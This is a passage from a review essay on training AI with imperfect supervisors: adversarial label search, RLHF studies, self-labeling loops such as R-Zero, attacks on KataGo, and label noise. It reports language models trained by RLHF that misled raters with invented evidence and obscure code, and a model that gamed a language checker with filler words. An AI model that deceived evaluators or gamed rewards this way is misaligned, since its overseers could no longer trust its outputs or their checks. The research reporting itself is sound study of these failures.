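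Adversarial training made the classifier somewhat harder to fool. Contractors using the tools needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. On ordinary passages there was little room for improvement, since each version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries. Between them, the four versions missed four distinct passages, and when the researchers reread these, they thought only one clearly described an injury. In another, somebody tells Logan that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. Four passages are a very small sample, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation that doubtful labels make up more of the apparent failures as the learner improves.

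We can't learn much from the project about how the doubtful labels affected the classifier, because the classifier hardly learned from the adversarial passages. According to dmz, it still classified more than 99 percent of the held-out edited passages as safe at an ordinary cutoff of 50 percent. dmz attributes this to the small model and to having only about 6,000 adversarial examples.

### Training as a search for convincing answers

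Reinforcement learning from human feedback also searches for the supervisor's mistakes, but varies the answer instead of the question. Suppose a rater approves 30 percent of wrong programs. If the learner can write ten different wrong programs for a problem, and the rater's verdicts are independent, the rater has a 97 percent chance of approving at least one. Training can then favor whatever made that program convincing.

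Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real raters. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, so most raters could not have read one in full. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

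The researchers knew the right answers because other people had settled the reading questions with no time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. These cases were therefore within human ability, but often too hard for a person with only three or ten minutes.

They trained two versions of the reading model. The reward model for one had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The reward model for the other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the raters' correlation with each other, which was 0.63.

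The table gives the raters' overall error rate and the share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rater error, before | Rater error, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
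| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even before RLHF, the raters' error rate on the reading task was only a little below the 50 percent expected by chance. With one of the trained models, it was above 50 percent. Guessing under time pressure would not cause that, so the model's arguments must have led raters toward wrong answers. Across the three experiments, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

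The raters had not become careless. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of the raters, depending on the experiment, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also examined how the outputs fooled people. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's invented quotations and statistics were more plausible, and it defended one answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, which raters found hard to follow, so they relied on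 running a few tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training passed every test its rater had thought of but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58 percent for the one written before training.

When the researchers instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

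### Bugs in the training setup

The reading result now looks much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study, and they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the reading models they trained with its code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

The training code cut each input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it found that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the learner's argument, not the passage. The learner usually could not tell which answer was right, and the reward model could not check. Training could therefore improve little except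 how convincing an argument sounded to someone who hadn't read the passage.

They corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model as well, and had the learner reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent.

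To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text clearly explains why the original model failed to improve. But the reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return, because accuracy did not fall. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which doesn't fit this result. The older model or the lack of reasoning may have been part of the cause. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

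Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the corrected model's wrong answers, 28 percent of all its answers, would fool people more often than before. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose raters approved 70 percent of the corrected model's wrong answers and 47 percent of the untrained model's, as in the original study. Unnoticed errors would then fall from 24 to 20 percent of all answers because wrong answers would be rarer, even though raters would catch a smaller share of them.

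The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Nobody has published a corrected version.

The error rates from before RLHF are the most reliable part of the original study. The raters had the full passage or could run the program, and they still misjudged 31 to 43 percent of outputs. The error rates after RLHF also describe real people misjudging real outputs, but it is unclear whether a competent developer's training would produce such outputs. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because human raters can't check long documents either. This argument has some merit, since a rater with three minutes has in effect read only part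 of the passage. But the published description of the experiment did not mention the missing text, and a developer would not normally train a model on questions it has no way to answer.

Chandna and colleagues think it is clearly true in theory that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the study shows much about how strong the effect is when developers train on feedback from hired raters.

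### Who can label mathematics and code?

Raters with better tools and more time should make fewer mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building a very large collection of human preferences for training reward models. After each round, they searched adversarially for comparisons similar to those their current reward model got wrong, and had these labeled next.

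In one experiment, the same annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons, each under different conditions. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and measured its average score on a group of benchmarks.

| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
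| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points from annotators who saw only the conversation and the answers is too small to mean much, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The gain was much larger with the full procedure, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but left them responsible for the verdict.

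The team concluded from its own experience that language models label mathematics and programming questions more reliably than human annotators, who may not be experts in every kind of problem. It doesn't report an accuracy comparison for these subjects. In a quality check across all objective comparisons, labels from people alone reached 81 percent agreement, higher than the 75 percent for labels from language models alone. The full method, which combined the two, reached 93 percent. Language models may therefore be better than people at judging proofs but worse at judging claims about movie plots. These figures are from 2025, and language models have since become much better at mathematics.

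Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons, and annotators discarded any they couldn't decide. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cases that annotators can't judge even with good tools. Researchers have tried stronger forms of help for those cases, including AI-written critiques and debates between models. Greater expertise doesn't remove the problem, since specialists wrote wrong reference answers for some questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

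### Do experts and crowdworkers prefer the same answers?

When a question has no single correct answer, experts and ordinary raters may want different things from an answer. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between language models' answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts in the relevant subject had judged each pair.

The two experts disagreed with each other about half the time. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these. Many of the differences involved a tie, but in 9.2 percent of the comparisons the experts preferred one answer and the crowdworkers preferred the other. Jha treats 9.2 percent as a minimum because comparisons on which each group agrees internally are probably easier. Opposite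 preferences were about as common, at 8.5 percent, in a second collection in which a benchmark's creators and outside experts judged the same answers.

Crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because the reversals on individual answers largely canceled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86 percent chance of at least one change in the ranking. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so the reversals could still affect them. A developer who switched from crowdworkers to experts would reverse at least one label in eleven, even on comparisons where each group seems sure of its answer. Jha did not train any reward models, so the effect on a finished system is unknown.

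If these differences came from mistakes, we would expect more of them on close calls. Jha sorted the comparisons by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. The groups' verdicts differed on 48 percent of comparisons between closely matched models and 51 percent of those between the most unequal ones. These percentages are higher than 23.6 because they include comparisons on which a group was split. The similar rates are some evidence against ordinary carelessness, but the gap between two models is a poor measure of how hard a particular comparison is. A weak and a strong model can both answer an easy question well, which makes choosing between their answers a close call.

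A better test would measure raters' accuracy on questions with known answers at several levels of difficulty. Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers but drew them at random, and Ziegler and colleagues compared only ordinary and adversarial passages. Neither study shows how quickly human accuracy declines as cases get harder.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) sorted their cases by clinical severity but had no known answers to check the ratings against. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session together, they independently scored each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

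The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. Only about 27 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from the raters. They disagreed most about the most severe cases, but slightly less about moderate cases than mild ones. By type of risk, they disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points in both categories, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for responses to people with ADHD.

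Raters agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2, including almost all of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter rater said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, but averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which doesn't reflect either one.

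Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because of different clinical philosophies, not measurement error. One prioritized avoiding harm, another prioritized keeping the user talking and willing to seek help, and the third emphasized the user's culture. By this account, many of the cases are contested, so hiring more psychiatrists would not settle them.

Some of the disagreement matters less for training because raters in RLHF usually just choose the better of two answers, and a rater who scores everything a point lower than a colleague may still rank the answers in the same order. But differences in strictness don't explain all of the disagreement. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for clear limits had a correlation of 0.90, while another's had a correlation of only 0.40, so the two evidently had different ideas of what makes a response good.

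A psychiatrist with a coherent philosophy can still be wrong. The psychiatrists disagreed about standards, such as whether a response should remind users that it comes from an AI, but they also agreed poorly on how likely a response is to lead someone to self-harm, which is a question of fact. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, even though clinicians normally know far more about a patient than one typed message reveals. One psychiatrist may have been right about the likelihood of harm and the others wrong, but the messages were invented, so there are no outcomes to check their ratings against.

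## What happens when the supervisor is another model, or the learner itself?

Human labels are expensive and often wrong on hard questions, so some developers let a model supply the labels. Researchers call these pseudo-labels, and training treats them as correct. In the most self-contained methods, the learner labels its own training questions. Searching for disagreement between the learner and its supervisor can't work when they are the same model, so these self-labeling methods look for questions that the learner answers inconsistently.

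### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built this kind of loop from a single language model and no outside data. One copy of the model, the questioner, writes mathematics problems, and a second copy, the solver, answers them. At the start of each round, the questioner trains while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers every new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, the questioner's reward is

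$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions worded much like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers match, and zero when all ten do. The questioner then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those whose pseudo-label won between three and seven of the ten votes. The solver trains on these by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever it gives the majority answer.

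A good reason to prefer split votes is that the reinforcement learning method learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same question, so the solver learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work that puts the most useful questions at a success rate of 50 percent. But that work is about how often the solver is correct, and R-Zero can only measure how often the solver agrees with itself.

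Suppose the solver answers "12" five times, "15" three times and "20" twice. The questioner gets the full reward, and the label is "12". If the right answer is 15, the next update makes the solver less likely to give it.

The questioner gets the most reward for questions that split the solver's votes, but on those questions the majority answer, which serves as the label, is also least reliable. Suppose the solver wavers between only two answers. If it gives the right one 90 percent of the time, a majority of nine votes will be right 99.9 percent of the time. At 55 percent, the majority will be right only 62 percent of the time, and at 45 percent it will usually be wrong. The questioner is therefore rewarded for finding the limit of the solver's competence, and as the solver improves, the questioner has to look for harder questions to keep the vote split.

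A question with no right answer can split the vote as evenly as a hard one, so R-Zero's questioner can receive the full reward for a contradictory problem. PAIRED's generator, by contrast, received no reward for an impossible maze, because its regret was zero.

### Falling label accuracy

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. In a separate analysis, Google's Gemini judged the labels over four rounds. The table's last column gives the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.6 before training.

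| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both show it falling steeply. Either judge may also have agreed with the solver on a question that had no right answer. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang acknowledged that the decline is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

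The solver kept improving for three rounds while its labels got worse, probably because a majority vote can be more accurate than the single answers that go into it. In the first round, the untrained solver's single answers matched GPT-4o's 48 percent of the time, but its majority answers matched 79 percent of the time. By the third round, the solver that supplied the labels matched GPT-4o 45 percent of the time with single answers and 63 percent with majority answers. It could still learn something from its own votes, but their advantage over single answers had shrunk from 31 points to 18.

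Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline, because models of different sizes began to decline at different levels of label accuracy. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model in the table peaked after the third, when 48.8 percent were right. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the small model declined in the second round, when its label accuracy had already fallen to 53.4 percent. Still, the larger model improved on even less accurate labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated data also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its existing biases.

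They also tried using one set of parameters for both the questioner and the solver. Label accuracy fell from 63.4 percent in the first round to 32.6 percent by the third, and the solver's score declined after the first round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. This would be a case of shared error, in which the questioner and the solver are wrong about a problem in the same way.

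Pseudo-labels also become less accurate over training when the questions are about images. In *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the questioner asks about an unlabeled image and a second copy of the model answers, with nearly the same reward and filter as in R-Zero. Another model estimated that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 72 percent in the first round to 65 percent in the second and 61 percent in the third. The answering model still improved, from 44 to 49 percent on the first round's questions. After three rounds, the smallest model did better than one trained on human labels in a test of visual hallucination (90.5 compared with 67.4), but worse on mathematics problems with diagrams (35.2 compared with 42.8). *VisPlay* reports training this model for five rounds but gives label accuracy only for the first three.

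### Questions with no answer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero and examined the questions as well as the labels. They had a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid, meaning complete, consistent and with an answer that could be graded. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. In a larger set of invalid questions from these rounds, the most common faults were contradictions (29 percent), problems with no solution (27 percent) and ambiguity (24 percent).

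In the fifth round, R-Zero's filter was about 1.7 times as likely to pass an invalid question as a valid one, and only 27.64 percent of the questions that passed were valid. Huang and colleagues had argued that the filter should improve the data by discarding questions with very low agreement among the solver's answers, since these are often ambiguous or badly posed. A likely reason for the result is that the filter also discards questions to which the solver mostly gives the same answer, and these are usually valid. A contradictory question more often splits the solver's answers, so it passes as a question of medium difficulty.

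When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the solver's average fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points in general reasoning. The filter selects questions of a useful difficulty, but it can't distinguish difficult questions from broken ones.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions hurt the solver by training the same base model on two versions of a 1,273-question dataset. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, with instructions to stay in the same area of mathematics and change the difficulty as little as possible. The two models did about equally well early in training, but the one trained on the repaired version finished with an average of 49.91, compared with 46.54 for the other.

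The base model scored 46.17 before training, so training on the unrepaired set gained almost nothing. This is good evidence that fixing the questions helps, but it doesn't show whether the invalid questions did harm or just took up 40 percent of the training set. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would help distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol's repairs may also have improved the questions in ways unrelated to validity.

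The second problem Li and colleagues found was repetition. R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording, but the questioner can keep the reward by rephrasing the same exercise or changing its numbers. In the fifth round, three types of exercise made up 59.5 percent of the sampled training questions. R-Zero's wording check had split the largest type into 22 clusters, so each version received only a small penalty.

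### Teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, lets the solver answer INVALID. Before the loop starts, the solver trains on questions from earlier R-Zero runs, 1,141 of them invalid and 802 valid. It earns 1 point for solving a valid question or rejecting an invalid one, and loses half a point for rejecting a valid one, to discourage it from rejecting questions just because they are hard.

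During the loop, the solver first checks each new question nine times. If more than half of its responses are INVALID, the questioner gets a penalty and the question is dropped. Otherwise, the solver answers ten more times, and the usual reward for a split vote applies. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the questioner gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise.

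R-Zero's average score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, well below the untrained model's. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth round, and at least 94.5 percent of its questions were valid from the fourth round on. In the tenth round, GPT-5.6-Sol also checked the majority answers to valid questions. It judged 54.69 percent of R-Quest's correct, but only 2.06 percent of R-Zero's, so by then almost all the labels R-Zero's solver learned from were wrong, even for valid questions.

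Both additions helped, but the validity check mattered more in long runs. Without it, the solver's performance collapsed in the later rounds, while without the repetition check it declined more gently and stayed above the base model's. The solver also had to keep training as a judge. When Li and colleagues used a judge that stayed fixed after its initial training, the best score in five rounds was 49.93, slightly lower than the 50.27 they got with no validity check.

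R-Quest is only partly self-supervised. Its loop runs without the stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, but that model first supplied the initial judgments of validity and the reference answers, and human reviewers settled some of the unresolved cases. GPT-5.6-Sol also assessed the questions at the end, so if it consistently misjudges some type of problem, R-Quest may have learned the mistake and the assessment would not reveal it. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence because they don't depend on GPT-5.6-Sol.

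The solver also rejects many valid questions. On 297 held-out questions, the tenth-round solver rejected 86 percent of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 73 percent, so it also rejected about 40 percent of the valid ones. The loop may do better because it uses a vote of nine, while this test used one response per question. But the questioner may still learn to avoid valid questions that the solver mistakes for invalid ones. The solver can also recognize that a question is valid without knowing the answer, as the 54.69 percent shows.

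### Do harder questions have to have worse labels?

In *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), labels seemed to get better as questions got harder. In each round, the method selects human-labeled problems that the current solver gets right 40 to 80 percent of the time, and the questioner writes new problems modeled on them. As the solver improves, harder problems enter this range. The solver trains on both the human-labeled problems and the generated ones.

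Zhang and colleagues measured how often the majority answer matched that of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. With a 4-billion-parameter model, agreement rose from 64.5 percent for the first questioner to 70.8 and then 76.5 percent. The questions also became harder over these rounds, with the untrained model failing on 58.1, 70.7 and then 73.9 percent of its attempts. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were similar.

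These figures aren't directly comparable with R-Zero's. R-Zero checked the labels that each round's solver produced, whereas Zhang and colleagues had the final, strongest solver answer the questions from every round. Their result therefore shows that the questioner learned to write harder questions that a fixed solver could answer more reliably, but not that the labels became more accurate during training. GPT-5.2 double-checked the pseudo-labels used in training, so the solver wasn't its own sole supervisor.

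The improvement also depended on training the questioner. When an untrained model wrote the questions, its acceptance rate fell as the problems it imitated got harder. Selecting the problems to imitate by difficulty raised the final mathematics score to 51.35, from 49.22 with problems of random difficulty. Sharing parameters between the questioner and the solver improved the results here, although it had made R-Zero worse. Perhaps shared misconceptions do less damage when real problems and a stronger model can correct them, but no experiment has tested this directly.

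### Running the code

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has a model propose and solve its own problems, but these are programming tasks, and a computer checks them by running the code. For example, the model might write a short program, choose an input and ask what the program returns. Running the program gives the answer whether or not the model can work it out. If the program crashes, the system can discard the task so that it isn't mistaken for a hard one.

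With this supervisor, a split vote among the solver's answers is no longer a sign that the label is doubtful. The label can be correct even when the solver is wrong nine times out of ten, so training isn't limited to what the solver would get right by majority vote.

More reliable labels did not always produce better mathematics scores. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, using a 4-billion-parameter model, Absolute Zero averaged 46.4 and R-Zero averaged 49.9. Zhang and colleagues found the two almost level at that size, and Absolute Zero ahead by about two points at 8 billion parameters. One possible reason is that Absolute Zero trains on code, whereas R-Zero trains on the kind of problem in the tests. These comparisons also end after about three rounds, before the worst of R-Zero's decline. Absolute Zero is limited to questions that can be settled by running a program, which excludes whether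 an essay is persuasive or whether a program is what a customer wanted.

### Go

In the board game Go, the supervisor also can't be wrong about the final result, because the rules determine who won. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing itself and is far better than any human professional. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

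The opponent is a poor player and loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically predicts with over 99 percent confidence that it will win, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that it learned a way of counting a group's adjacent empty points that fails when the stones form a loop. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu notes that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large loop.

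Self-play failed to correct this because the network helped produce its own training targets. KataGo's network has two main outputs, one that suggests moves and one that estimates the chance of winning. The move output learns to imitate the result of a search through possible continuations, but the network itself guides that search and evaluates the positions it reaches. Searching further helps only somewhat. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

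The second output learns to predict who wins the self-play game. That label is always correct for the game played, but KataGo chose both sides' moves. If KataGo fails to detect that the ring can be captured, neither side tries to capture it, and the result makes the ring look safe. The search for hard cases had the same weakness as the player, so it rarely produced the cases that would have exposed that weakness.

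This differs from R-Zero's problem because once somebody finds a ring position and plays it out properly, the rules give the right label, and even amateurs can see how to defend. Retraining on such positions should therefore work, and it did against a fixed opponent. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new version at a modest search setting. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47 percent of games against a version with a much larger search, still by capturing a ring.

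In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of more retraining. They found a new attack that doesn't use a ring and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at a moderate search setting. It tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Wu added positions from this attack and from a newer ring attack to the training data, but another ring attack then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even with a large search.

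The researchers next tried nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that opponent. After each round, the program won more than 95 percent of games against the opponent it had just trained on. But the ninth and last opponent won 42 percent of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent, trained separately with less than 5 percent of the program's computing power, won 81 percent when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Retraining had made the program harder to exploit, but it had not learned a general defense against rings and still lost to variations that make little difference to a human player.

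Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network caused KataGo's vulnerability. They replaced its network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, and trained it from scratch by self-play to about the level of top human players. It lost 78 percent of games to a retrained ring attack. They conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses gives a player little reason to explore. They didn't train a program another way to test this, but they suggest methods that use a varied population of opponents. They also recommend looking for ways to find attacks with less computing power, since training the opponents in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defense.

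## Do the supervisor's errors average out in training?

A learner can still learn the right answer when some training labels are wrong, provided the errors are random rather than systematic. The correct labels can then outnumber the wrong ones, as in a majority vote among raters. If each label is independently right 70 percent of the time, the majority of 25 labels is right 98 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

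Developers often collect only one label per case, but similar averaging takes place across cases that the learner treats alike. Take 1,000 similar questions whose true answer is "yes", and suppose the supervisor labels 700 of them "yes" and 300 "no". If the learner gives "yes" a probability of p on all of them, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The learner is less confident than it should be, but it still prefers "yes" on all 1,000 questions. A learner that memorized each label separately would lose this benefit. The simulated robots that learned to cross a grid despite 30 percent random labels benefited from the same kind of averaging.

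Now suppose the supervisor has a misconception and labels all 1,000 questions "no". The loss is lowest at p = 0, where the learner matches the supervisor perfectly and is always wrong. More data makes the learner more certain. Under Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a probability from experience, a learner that has seen n identical labels assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next label being the same. That is 92 percent after 10 wrong labels and 99.9 percent after 1,000.

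If the supervisor is equally likely to err on true "yes" and true "no" cases, averaging works only if its error rate is below 50 percent on each kind of case, not just on average. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states a general version, in which the error rates for the two true answers must add up to less than 1 on every input. A supervisor that is wrong on only 2 percent of cases violates this if its errors include every case of one kind.

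### How the search interferes with averaging

An adversarial search can stop even random supervisor errors from averaging out. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 cases that the learner already gets right, and makes random mistakes on 20 of them. In an ordinary dataset, the 980 correct labels would outweigh the 20 wrong ones. But a search that keeps only cases where the supervisor and learner disagree would discard the 980 and keep the 20. Labeling those 20 again would correct most of them, because a random mistake rarely happens twice on the same case.

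Relabeling doesn't correct a systematic error. While the learner gives the right answer, it disagrees with the supervisor, so the search keeps finding cases of the same kind and the supervisor keeps labeling them wrongly. The disagreements stop once the learner adopts the supervisor's answer, which looks to the developer as if training has repaired a weakness.

The search also gives these cases more influence on training. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 80 percent of a kind of case that makes up 1 percent of ordinary data. Among 10,000 ordinary cases, it gives 80 wrong labels of this kind, and the learner may still get these cases right because of what it learns from the other 9,900. If the search fills half of a dataset of the same size with this kind of case, the supervisor gives 4,000 such labels.

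Asking several supervisors helps less when they share errors, as AI models often do. If k supervisors' errors have an average correlation of c, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent supervisors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges were worth about 3.5.

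### Random errors in the reward

Most recent experiments on wrong labels use reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker compares each final answer with a reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the benefit of being correct is

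$$J = 1 - a - b$$

If the errors are random and J is positive, training still favors correct answers, but more weakly.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which leaves J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that a given model will learn.

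The damage done by a wrong reference answer can also depend on whether the learner ever produces that answer. If it never does, all its solutions earn 0, and it learns nothing from that problem. If it sometimes does, training rewards the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the model's average score on six benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

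| Share of wrong reference answers | Answers the model was unlikely to produce | Wrong answers the model had produced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90 percent of the reference answers were wrong answers of the first type, the model gained 11 points, even though only about 80 problems had correct reference answers. When 90 percent were the model's own mistakes, it ended up worse than before training.

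Early in training, the model also improved on the mislabeled problems, apparently because methods it learned from correctly labeled problems carried over. Yang and colleagues used this early improvement to repair labels. When the model's majority answer to a problem became steadily more common and matched its usual majority answer from earlier rounds, they made it the new reference answer. When half of the reference answers were wrong, and the wrong ones were the model's own mistakes, this raised the score from 35.5 to 41.9. With 90 percent wrong, it raised the score only to 25.1, about the same as the model's starting score.

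The proof that correct answers emerge assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label. This is doubtful for cases chosen because the model fails on them. The experiment doesn't test such cases, because the researchers set the share of wrong labels but didn't target hard problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has the same limitation. The researchers picked problems at random and replaced each reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those with clean labels when up to 30 percent of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent wrong, while Llama got worse once 50 percent were wrong. The wrong answers matched the model's typical mistakes, but similar problems elsewhere in the data still had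 correct labels.

### Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied checkers that make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20 to 90 percent correct. Random errors at rates of 20 or 50 percent mostly just delayed this improvement.

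Systematically rejecting correct answers usually delayed learning too, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then got better at arithmetic.

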